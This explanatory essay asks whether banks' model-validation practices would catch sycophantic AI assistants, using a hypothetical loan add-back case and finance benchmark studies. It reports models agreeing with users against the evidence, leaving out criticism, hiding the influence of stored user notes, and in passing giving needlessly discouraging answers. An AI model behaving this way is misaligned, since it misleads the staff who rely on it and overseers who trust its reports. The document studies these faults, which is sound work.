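# Can effective-challenge standards catch sycophantic AI advisors inside banks?

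## AI assistants in banks and how banks check their models

An AI assistant inside a bank is a large language model that the bank has set up for its staff to question. Employees use it to summarise documents, look up internal policy, draft credit memos (which set out the case for or against a loan) and get a second opinion on a decision. Banks have long checked the mathematical models they rely on. Their supervisors have for years asked that these models face "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed.

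Language models tend to shift their answers towards what the user already believes, a known weakness that researchers call sycophancy. This makes their second opinion least useful when the user is about to make a mistake and most needs one. It is not at all clear that a bank's existing checks would expose the problem.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Because the predictions are probabilistic and the responses can change with the context, Breeden (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, considers general-purpose language models significantly harder to validate than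 systems that mainly retrieve documents.

As supplied by its developer, the model has no access to a particular borrower's accounts or to the bank's lending policy. The bank writes standing instructions that set out the assistant's job and its limits. It also connects a search system that finds relevant passages in the bank's own files and adds them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Breeden thinks retrieval gives a bank better control and transparency, but it needs a suitable library of documents and a lot of development work, so most teams experiment first with a general model.

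Many assistants also have tools that let them run calculations, query databases or start tasks in other systems. Some keep a memory of the user's role, earlier questions or preferences from one session to the next. In *Future-Ready by Design*, a 2026 letter to shareholders, JPMorganChase's chief operating officer describes a new Employee Assistant as a "personalized" agent that staff can use to get help and take action across the firm.

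Before each answer, software combines the instructions, the retrieved passages, any tool results and stored notes, and the user's message into one long input, and the model continues from there. A borrower's audited accounts and the loan officer's hunch about the borrower are therefore part of the same input. Labels can mark where each part came from, but no fixed rule stops the hunch from influencing the answer to a factual question. By contrast, a conventional credit-scoring model takes a set list of fields, such as income, debts and payment history, none of which records what the loan officer hopes.

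### What banks use assistants for in 2026

The largest US banks have given most of their staff access to AI assistants. In summer 2024, JPMorganChase released LLM Suite, which gives employees access to language models in a secure environment. JPMorganChase (2025) reported that it had onboarded 200,000 users within eight months. A later American Banker profile, *Lori Beer is turning JPMorganChase into an AI-native bank*, reports that the platform serves 250,000 of the bank's roughly 320,000 employees.

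In *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026), Citigroup's chief information officer says that 87% of employees have adopted Stylus, a tool that summarises, translates and compares documents, and that they have had 65 million interactions with it. Kell also reports that 90% of Bank of America's workers use an internal assistant called Erica for Employees.

These are the banks' own counts, and they measure somewhat different things. An "onboarded" user may have logged in only once. Kell describes another Bank of America tool, EricaAssist, as generative AI but does not use the term for Erica for Employees, so the 90% may include people who use something simpler than a language model. The figures also don't separate employees who want a summary from those who want to know whether a decision is sound, and sycophancy matters far more for the second group.

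JPMorganChase's chief information officer, Lori Beer, told Fortune (2026) that some employees still use LLM Suite for simple jobs such as summaries and slides, while others use it to build their own assistants. At the bank's 2026 company update, an executive from its asset and wealth management business described a project that began with 200 people who work on controls. Each of them had to read more than 50 pages, compare the contents and ask the right questions. The bank wrote 80 prompts for the task and has since extended the technology to 3,000 people. This work goes beyond summarising, because choosing the right questions about controls takes judgement.

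Credit work is moving in the same direction. In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a set of agents for financial firms, covering credit memos among other documents, according to Almazora's (2026) *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

With staff-facing advice, an employee asks a question, reads the AI's answer and makes a decision, which is recorded under the employee's name. EricaAssist belongs in this group even though it is used during customer calls, because it prompts more than 18,000 service representatives, who choose what to say. Banks also use AI in customer chatbots and automated decisions. Chatbots answer the public. Bank of America's original Erica has handled more than 3.5 billion client interactions, and Citigroup launched an AI wealth advisor called Citi Sky in April 2026. In automated decisions, a system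 acts on its own output, for example by blocking a suspicious card payment.

The boundary is getting harder to draw. Almazora cites a KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. At UBS, agents gather information from meetings, accounts and emails and send financial advisors thousands of alerts a day. Once an advisor approves a transaction, the agents can execute the trade or transfer the money. BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins and a human manager who reviews their work. Morgan Stanley says it will keep human oversight at all times and give agents no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

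In these arrangements, the person's main contribution is often to approve or reject an output. Bankers call it keeping a human in the loop when a person must approve an output before anyone uses it. Beer wants this at JPMorganChase, along with monitoring of what the models produce. But approval is a weaker check if the analysis already leans towards what the approver wanted.

### Who checks a model

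Banks used models to score loan applicants, price bonds and estimate losses long before language models existed. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. US supervisors issued guidance on managing this risk in 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, and the full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies left generative AI outside the new guidance's formal scope, but the guidance's description of who does what is still the natural place to start.

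The developer builds the model, and the agencies say good development begins with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. An assistant usually has at least two developers. An AI company trains the underlying language model, and a team at the bank writes the instructions and connects the documents and tools. The bank's team may know little about how the AI company trained the model. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but they still consider it important to validate vendor products.

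When employees build their own assistants, as some do at JPMorganChase, the developer may also be the user. Breeden adds that many language-model projects belong to teams that have never managed a model and don't know that model risk requirements exist.

Business users, such as loan officers, financial advisors and traders, act on a model's output. They also help check the model because they know the business. The agencies expect them to question its methods or assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". This trigger is sensible for most models but poor for catching sycophancy, because an answer that agrees with the user is what the user expected.

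The validator examines the model, generally before its first use, and reports its errors and limits. Validators often work in a separate group from developers, and the agencies mention misaligned incentives between the two groups as a conflict of interest that banks should manage. The agencies care about how rigorous and effective the review is and do not insist on a particular organisational structure.

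Internal auditors assess whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They generally do not repeat the model validation.

Examiners from a bank's external supervisor read its records, question its staff and judge how well it manages its risks. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. Their questions included whether AI systems can reach data beyond their authorised limits, whether the bank can shut them down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards.

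*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October the questions extended to Chinese-developed technology and the control of increasingly autonomous systems. Most of these questions concern whether the bank has its systems under control, not whether the systems give good advice. A bank could therefore satisfy an examiner on all of them even if its assistant agreed with everybody.

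In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a more systematic framework for examiners to assess how banks use AI in normal business. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. The framework (OCC, 2026) includes components on testing, human-in-the-loop controls, and internal audit and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework supplements banks' existing model risk practices and does not create a separate regime for AI. Much therefore depends on what those practices can detect.

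### The three parts of validation

Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and finding its limits. The 2026 guidance divides it into three parts, illustrated here with an ordinary model that predicts which small businesses will default on their loans.

The conceptual soundness review examines a model's design, its assumptions and the evidence from its development. A validator might ask why the developer chose particular variables and whether the data include a recession.

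Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the model gave each business in a group a 2% chance of default, the validator checks whether roughly 2% of them defaulted.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model in use still performs as expected, for instance after the bank starts lending in a new region or interest rates rise sharply.

How much scrutiny a model receives depends on its materiality, which the agencies define by the model's purpose and how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. They suggest portfolio size as one possible measure. This works for a model that predicts defaults in a known book of loans, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that employees ask about anything from a $5 million loan to the travel policy.

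Breeden also notes that model risk teams have historically focused on validation and done limited monitoring. He argues that the balance must shift toward monitoring for language models, because a validator's approval cannot guarantee that a model will work properly even on its first day of use.

### A loan that depends on one judgement

In a hypothetical case, a loan officer is reviewing a company that had cash flow of $2.16 million last year. Its debt service, the interest and repayments due over the year, is $2.0 million. Its cash flow is therefore 1.08 times its debt service, below the bank's minimum of 1.25. To meet that minimum, the company would need cash flow of $2.5 million, $340,000 more than it had.

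The accounts include $0.4 million of costs that the company describes as one-off, and the officer wants to close the gap by adding them back to cash flow. Lenders do this routinely because they care about the cash a business will have in future, and the bill for repairing a flooded warehouse is a poor guide to that. The add-back raises cash flow to $2.56 million and the ratio to 1.28, so the loan passes.

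But the accounts show the same costs in each of the last three years. A cost that recurs every year is a running cost, whatever the company calls it, and the cash spent on it can't go to the bank.

The officer asks the bank's assistant, which has access to the accounts and the lending policy, about the add-back. If he asks neutrally whether it is justified, the assistant rejects it and points to the three years of repeated costs. If he mentions that he thinks the add-back is fair, the assistant calls it reasonable, even though the accounts and the policy are the same.

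The second answer contains no false figures or misquoted rules. The ratio is 1.28 with the $0.4 million added back. Read alone, the answer looks like competent credit work, and an officer who has just been told he is right has little reason to rephrase his question. His memo goes to the approver with a ratio above the minimum, and it may well include a line saying that he checked the adjustment with the assistant. The fault shows only when someone compares the two answers, and the bank normally has just one of them.

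By then, a developer has tested this assistant, a validator has approved it, and internal audit has reviewed the process. An examiner may also have asked to see the paperwork. Would any of their checks find this?

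## What counts as sycophancy

The assistant's wrong answer to the loan officer about the add-back is sycophantic because the assistant gets the question right when it doesn't know what he thinks. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an AI system in finance as sycophantic if it makes mistakes that it would not have made without knowledge about the current user.

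Sycophancy occurs when a user's beliefs or wishes move an assistant's answer away from what the evidence supports. An answer that stays the same whatever the user thinks isn't sycophantic, even if it is wrong. An answer that changes because the search system happened to find different documents the second time isn't sycophantic either.

An assistant might also reject the add-back on one run and accept it on the next without seeing any user opinion, so one pair of answers is weak evidence of sycophancy. The definition compares how often the assistant errs with and without a stated view, meaning any opinion or preference of the user that the assistant can see, in the prompt or in stored notes.

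Everyday usage is looser. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) uses "overly flattering or agreeable", a phrase from OpenAI's post about the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. That definition would include compliments, which do little harm in a bank if the analysis is sound. An assistant can praise the officer's question and still reject his add-back, or be curt and still err in his favour.

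A "mistake" need not be a false statement, either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as "inappropriate agreement", or endorsing what the user said when the situation called for a correction or at least a caveat. Their examples include leaving out a relevant concern and matching the user's level of certainty.

### The forms it takes

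Suppose the officer asks a neutral question and the assistant rejects the add-back. If he replies that he doesn't think that's right, and the assistant apologises and accepts the add-back although he has told it nothing new about the borrower, it has given way to a rebuttal. Zhao and colleagues separate messages that only reject the assistant's answer from messages that also propose a different one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SycEval, in which the pushback escalates from a simple objection to an appeal to the speaker's credibility, then a justification and finally a citation. In a bank, the appeal to credibility might be "I've been lending to manufacturers for twenty years."

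The assistant can also adopt a view the user states at the start, as it does when the officer mentions he thinks the add-back is fair. This is harder to spot than a reversal, because a reversal leaves both answers in the transcript for a reviewer to compare.

An assistant over-praises a draft mostly by leaving out serious criticism. For example, an analyst pastes in a credit memo she wrote and asks for comments. The assistant compliments the structure and suggests a shorter introduction. If she had said a colleague wrote it, the assistant would have pointed out that the memo never mentions that one customer accounts for 60% of the borrower's revenue.

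Sometimes the assistant endorses what the user has done or plans to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. Some of its test statements describe situations that could arise at work. In one, the user considers pretending to have sent documents earlier, and in another, pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. In a bank, a relationship manager might tell the credit approver that a file is complete while the property valuation is still outstanding, then ask the assistant for help with a follow-up email. The assistant would be sycophantic if it called his approach a sensible way to keep the deal moving.

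An assistant that remembers a user's preferences can be sycophantic even when the user expresses no view. Its notes might record that a bank officer usually accepts management's adjustments. When he asks a neutral question about an add-back, the assistant approves it because of those notes. Careful phrasing won't protect him from this, and he may not know the notes exist.

### Faults and features that look similar

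Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a loan covenant that appears in no document. They usually do this whatever the user thinks, so the error usually remains when the user's stated view is removed. But the invention is a symptom of sycophancy if the assistant supports the officer with an accounting rule that doesn't exist, and produces that rule only for people who favour the add-back. Requiring the assistant to quote its sources might stop the invention but not the sycophancy, because the assistant could still support the officer with real quotations.

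Over-reliance is a fault in how people use an answer. An officer who copies the assistant's conclusion into his memo without opening the accounts is relying on it too heavily, whether or not he wanted that conclusion. Sycophancy probably makes the habit worse, but a bank would address sycophancy by changing the assistant, whereas it would reduce over-reliance by changing what its staff do.

Ordinary personalisation is legitimate. An assistant can explain debt service to a new analyst and skip the explanation for the head of credit, as long as both get the same conclusion and important caveats. A stored preference for short answers is a borderline case, because the assistant might shorten an answer by leaving out substance, such as a sentence about three years of repeated costs.

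Bank policy also affects answers independently of the evidence. An assistant told never to recommend a loan below the 1.25 minimum will reject a borrower at 1.24 whom a sensible lender might accept. The rule may be a bad one, but following it isn't sycophancy, because it applies to everyone, whatever the user's opinion. By contrast, an assistant told to be supportive of colleagues may give each one a different answer depending on what they think, which is sycophancy even though the bank caused it.

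An assistant should change its answer when the user supplies new evidence. If the officer explains that all the recurring costs came from a plant the company sold in December, and attaches the sale contract, the assistant should reconsider the add-back. If he mentions the sale but has no document, it can say that the add-back might be fair if the contract confirms the sale. If he only repeats himself more firmly, he has given no new evidence about the borrower, so the assistant has no reason to change its answer.

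The difference between sycophancy and reasonable updating isn't always clear, because an experienced lender's opinion is itself weak evidence. One reasonable check is whether the assistant would change its answer as much if someone with no stake in the loan made the same remark. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Atwell and colleagues, who used a Bayesian framework (a mathematical account of how far evidence should shift a belief) to argue that rational updating alone does not explain sycophancy.

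### Hard cases

If the officer is right and the assistant agrees with him, there is no error and so no sycophancy. A harder case is an assistant that answers a neutral question wrongly and gets it right only after the user states the correct view. SycEval calls this "progressive" sycophancy and calls abandoning a correct answer "regressive". Yang and colleagues focus on the regressive kind because moving to a correct answer isn't clearly an error, and the definition here excludes the progressive kind for the same reason. Progressive sycophancy should still worry a bank, because an assistant that follows a correct opinion without checking it would probably follow an incorrect one too, and the officer learns nothing he didn't already believe.

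Competent lenders could disagree about whether a borrower's expansion into a new region is a strength or a risk. Neither answer would be wrong in the way the assistant's answer about the add-back was. But if the assistant confidently tells the loan officer that the expansion is a strength and the credit approver that it is a weakness, it has overstated the evidence to at least one of them.

ELEPHANT, another benchmark that Yang and colleagues use, applies this idea to personal disputes. It contains 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same dispute from opposite sides, and it counts a model as sycophantic if the model clears both parties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead classify the user's claim before they grade the response. Their categories are valid claims, invalid claims, contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. Their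 automated grader matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 275 of 299 examples, so some verdicts are still open to dispute even under this fairly elaborate scheme.

Investment advice is different because some preferences should change the answer. A client who needs her savings for a house in two years should get different advice from one who is investing for thirty, and so should a client who can't tolerate losses. These circumstances and preferences are part of the problem the advisor is trying to solve, so they should affect which portfolio the assistant recommends, but not its estimates of a fund's fees or possible losses. The advisor's own enthusiasm for a fund shouldn't affect the recommendation or the estimates.

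Zhao and colleagues also consider whether the assistant admits that a preference influenced its answer. An advisor who reads "I chose this fund because you usually favour technology" can at least discount the recommendation. Disclosure makes the error easier to catch, but it doesn't make the recommendation any better for the client.

### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with preference training, which comes after the model has learned to produce text and follow instructions. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. It uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

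In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a score, $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user is wrong about something, and 100 raters must choose between an answer that corrects the user and one that agrees. Most of the raters can't check the facts, and 60 choose the answer that agrees. A reward model trained on these choices will score that answer about 0.41 higher. The next stage of training then pushes the language model towards agreement, because the score doesn't include whether the raters knew the right answer.

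*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, provided early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers described pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, then used logistic regression to find which features predicted people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as good as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. With other features equal, people tended to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

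Newer work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues complicates this account. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and the agreeable answer should have been preferred.

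The datasets disagreed most sharply when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. So it matters a lot who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge. Even if the ratings are sound, a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

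Developers also use language models as raters, and the grading criteria can favour agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small model on criteria that emphasised the value and, separately, on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value emphasised and 36.9% with its opposite. The difference is small, especially since the researchers had picked the 20 values as likely to produce one.

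Yang and colleagues challenge the usual explanation more directly. They tested three open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. In all nine model-benchmark combinations, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3, for example, abandoned correct answers 78.4% of the time as a raw text predictor, 60.5% after instruction training and 63.8% after preference training.

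These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and may not be a good guide to the much larger ones that banks buy. Still, the results suggest that preference training only partly explains sycophancy. Yang and colleagues attribute more of it to earlier training stages, including the example conversations that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. A bank that asked its vendor only about human feedback could miss most of the cause.

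### How often models do it

The best-known measurement, by Cheng and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deception. The researchers then used a language model to identify responses that explicitly affirmed the user's action.

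The study's headline finding, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, appears to refer to an average gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human level. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, against a human baseline of zero. They affirmed 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to 49.

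The measure leaves out responses that took no explicit side, so on the advice questions the median model had only 885 of 3,027 responses left to count. Cheng and colleagues also compare models with people, whereas the definition of sycophancy compares a model with itself. A model that was lenient towards everyone, whatever they wanted to hear, would also do badly on their test.

The personalisation experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closer to the definition, because it changes only the information the model has about the user. They gave 14 models the same 3,298 prompts with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a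 profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a bank's choice of model could affect the rate far more than whether it turns on memory.

The profile had almost the same average effect on high-stakes claims as on medium-stakes ones. Even without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. The people in the profiles were synthetic and the researchers designed the prompts to elicit inappropriate agreement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in normal use. Georgetown Law wants AI companies to run and publish their own comparisons of short and long memory.

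Developers also report on sycophancy in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but says that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. A bank can't tell from an improvement over the previous model how often the new one will agree with a mistaken loan officer.

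Anthropic adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, meaning needlessly discouraging ones. A developer could reduce agreement by making a model more negative, but a bank would gain little from an assistant that objected to every loan. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault, which they call inappropriate pushback.

### What agreement does to the user

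Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

Endorsement made participants more convinced that they were in the right. On a seven-point scale, those who received it rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined disputes, and 1.04 points higher after discussing their own disputes in live conversations. In the live conversations, they were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

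The study had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so balanced wording may not solve the problem. A loan officer who reads that there are arguments on both sides of his add-back may well take that as permission.

Making replies sound machine-like instead of warm had no significant effect on participants' judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI and not a person, but it influenced them just as much. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and an assistant that quotes audited accounts and the bank's own policy will probably seem very objective.

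A credit decision is very different from a quarrel with a friend because the officer has figures to check and a colleague has to approve the loan. Yang and colleagues cite other research that links sycophantic models to overconfidence and finds that they mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. A junior analyst's position is closer to that of these novices.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. A bank that judges its assistant by staff ratings, or by how many employees keep using it, could easily count a sycophantic assistant as a success.

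## How far assistants give way in financial work

Researchers can usually look up the answer to a question about a company's accounts, so finance is a good place to measure how often an assistant switches from a right answer to a wrong one because of a user's view. Zhao and colleagues, who work for the AI vendor Writer, published a direct test of this in April 2026.

### The questions and the pressure

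The test questions came from two sets with known answers, FinanceBench and Finance Agent. In FinanceBench, the model receives the relevant pages of a company's annual or quarterly report and must extract or calculate the answer. One question is about Amazon's days payable outstanding in 2017, a measure of how long the company takes to pay its suppliers. Finance Agent is harder because the model must first use tools to find the information. One of its questions is how fast Palantir's revenue grew each year, on average, from 2021 to 2024.

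The researchers tested eight models under three kinds of pressure. In a rebuttal, the user says the model's answer is wrong, whether or not it is, and asks it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposes a specific wrong answer. In the third kind, the model receives a note about the user's preferences or past work, which point away from the right answer, but the user makes no argument. The note appears either in the prompt or as the result of a tool call, as an assistant's stored notes might.

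Another language model wrote these notes after seeing the correct answers. In the Palantir note, a senior analyst has "flagged and escalated" AI assistants for calculating growth above 18%, and can approve or reject AI tools for the team. In the Amazon note, the user's team calculates the ratio from year-end payables and does not adjust for changes in inventory. As a control, the researchers tried harmless notes, such as one about a user who likes two decimal places and reads in dark mode.

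### Arguing does less damage than a note

The table shows the percentage of FinanceBench questions that each model answered correctly. The last column gives the results when a second model first tried to remove the preferences from the prompt.

| Model | No pressure | Contradiction | Preferences in prompt | Preferences through tool | Prompt, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83 | 84 | 47 | 43 | 65 |
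| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 87 | 49 | 79 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 45 | 45 or 62 | 61 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 69 | 55 | 73 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 24 | 39 | 61 |
| GLM-4.7 | 81 | 70 | 27 | 45 | 58 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79 | 76 | 27 | 35 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 66 | 32 | 33 | 65 |

The contrast is clearest in GPT-5.2. Its accuracy stayed at 87% when it was contradicted and rose to 91% after a plain rebuttal, presumably because it corrected some wrong answers on the second attempt. But its accuracy fell to 49% when the prompt included an opposing preference. A bank that tested GPT-5.2 only by arguing with it would have concluded that it wasn't sycophantic.

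The harmless notes left every model between 80% and 85%, so the mere presence of information about the user doesn't explain the falls.

Zhao and colleagues describe the damage from rebuttals and contradictions as low to modest, which seems a bit generous. On FinanceBench, average accuracy across the eight models drops from 84% to 77% after a rebuttal and to 71% after a contradiction. On Finance Agent, the average drops from 52% to 37% after a contradiction, not far above the 32% average when the prompt includes preferences. Kimi K2 Thinking drops from 50% to 22% when a user proposes a wrong answer.

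Preferences usually lowered scores less when they came through a tool than in the prompt, but Opus 4.5 was an exception on Finance Agent. It scored 65% without pressure, 66% with preferences in the prompt and 54% when they came through a tool.

### What the models admitted

The researchers also used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to measure the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of all answers in which the assistant acknowledged that the user's preferences had influenced it. On Finance Agent, when the preferences came through a tool, the rate was zero for Opus 4.5 and 2% for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged the influence in 54% of its answers but got only 28% of the questions right.

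A second measure is the share of wrong answers that came without an acknowledgement. In the same setting, it was 100% for both Claude models and 95% for GPT-5.2. The Palantir analyst would see a growth rate close to the one he has always argued for, with no mention of his opinion, and would probably take it as independent confirmation.

Zhao and colleagues consider a wrong answer that acknowledges the note's influence nearly the best behaviour, because somebody can monitor it. They consider a correct answer without an acknowledgement less than ideal. This seems too strict, since a model that ignored the note has no influence to acknowledge. The second measure is more useful for a bank, because a low acknowledgement rate is only worrying when the answers are wrong.

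### How much filtering recovers

The main attempted fix used a separate language model to remove biased preferences from the input before the first model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score on FinanceBench from 49% to 67%, recovering a little under half of what it had lost. The average across all eight models rose from 38% to 65%, still well short of 84%. On Finance Agent, the average rose from 32% to 43%, but filtering improved the scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 little or not at all when the prompt contained preferences.

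The researchers blame the filtering model's limited ability and the technical nature of the preferences. The Amazon note, for example, reads like an ordinary record of how a team defines a ratio, and a filter that removed every such record would also remove a lot of what the assistant needs to know.

They also tried labelling the misleading notes with a reliability score of 0.05 and the company documents with 0.95. Opus 4.5 improved from 55% to 83%, while GPT-5 Nano didn't improve at all. The researchers knew which information was misleading because they had commissioned it, but a bank would have to work that out for itself. Training a smaller open model on examples with misleading notes raised its accuracy only from 36% to 38%.

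### How much weight the figures can bear

These results show how far a model can be pushed but give little evidence of how often that happens. Real stored notes are often irrelevant, and some are right. Nobody writes them knowing the correct answer and under instructions to steer the assistant away from it.

Some of the measured errors may not be sycophancy either. A team is entitled to its own definition of days payable outstanding, and an assistant that follows that definition and says so has arguably done its job, even though FinanceBench would mark the answer wrong. The Palantir note is a better example of sycophancy, because an analyst's power to reject AI tools has no bearing on how fast the company grew.

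The paper's two main tables give different FinanceBench scores for Sonnet 4.5 with preferences in the prompt, 62% in one and 45% in the other. The table with 62% lists 45% for contradiction, so its two numbers may be swapped. If so, Sonnet 4.5 resisted contradiction better than that table shows. Gemini and DeepSeek have smaller mismatches on Finance Agent. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are.

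Finance Agent scores are also noisy. DeepSeek dropped from 47% to 34% with only a harmless note added, so the 11-point fall for Opus 4.5 could be largely chance. The FinanceBench result for preferences in the prompt is much more reliable, because every model lost at least 25 points, even on the more favourable figure for Sonnet 4.5.

Writer sells AI systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although the paper doesn't present a product that solves the problem. Models released since the paper may do better or worse.

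### Advice that people like

Investment advice rarely has a single right answer, so researchers need other ways to judge it. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) gave each participant the profile of a fictional investor. An AI advisor asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, which the participant ranked. The researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

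Thirty-one people tried two versions of the advisor, one instructed to be extroverted and agreeable and the other to be conscientious and more reserved. Participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.12 with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted advisor and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. But they were more willing to use the extroverted advisor again (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9). The extroverted advisor used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks.

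The advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The study also had so few participants that the gap in advice quality could be partly due to chance. The extroverted advisor was cheerful whatever the user thought, so the study isn't strictly about sycophancy, but it adds to the evidence that users' ratings are a poor guide to the quality of advice.

A separate group of 29 participants compared an advisor personalised to the investor's preferences with an unpersonalised one. When the personalised advisor had understood the preferences correctly, the correlation with the expert was 0.48. When it had mostly misunderstood them, the correlation was −0.23, worse than the 0.11 for the unpersonalised advisor. Wrong information about a user can evidently do harm even if nobody intended to mislead. Participants could barely tell the two advisors apart.

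Experienced people can also do worse with AI advice. In an experiment for Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked them to forecast where it would go. Some consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the ChatGPT users made less accurate forecasts and were more optimistic and overconfident.

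Sycophancy could explain this if ChatGPT encouraged executives who were already hopeful, but so could biases in the model's own forecasts. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts are too optimistic, extend past trends too far and have confidence intervals that are too narrow. A model with these faults would probably be bullish about a stock whose price had been rising steeply, whatever the executive thought. The experiment is good evidence that talking to a colleague can be worth more than talking to an AI, but it gives only weak evidence of the reason.

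People tend to follow AI recommendations only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then showed each an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Four in five revised their choices, typically moving about halfway towards the recommendation. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

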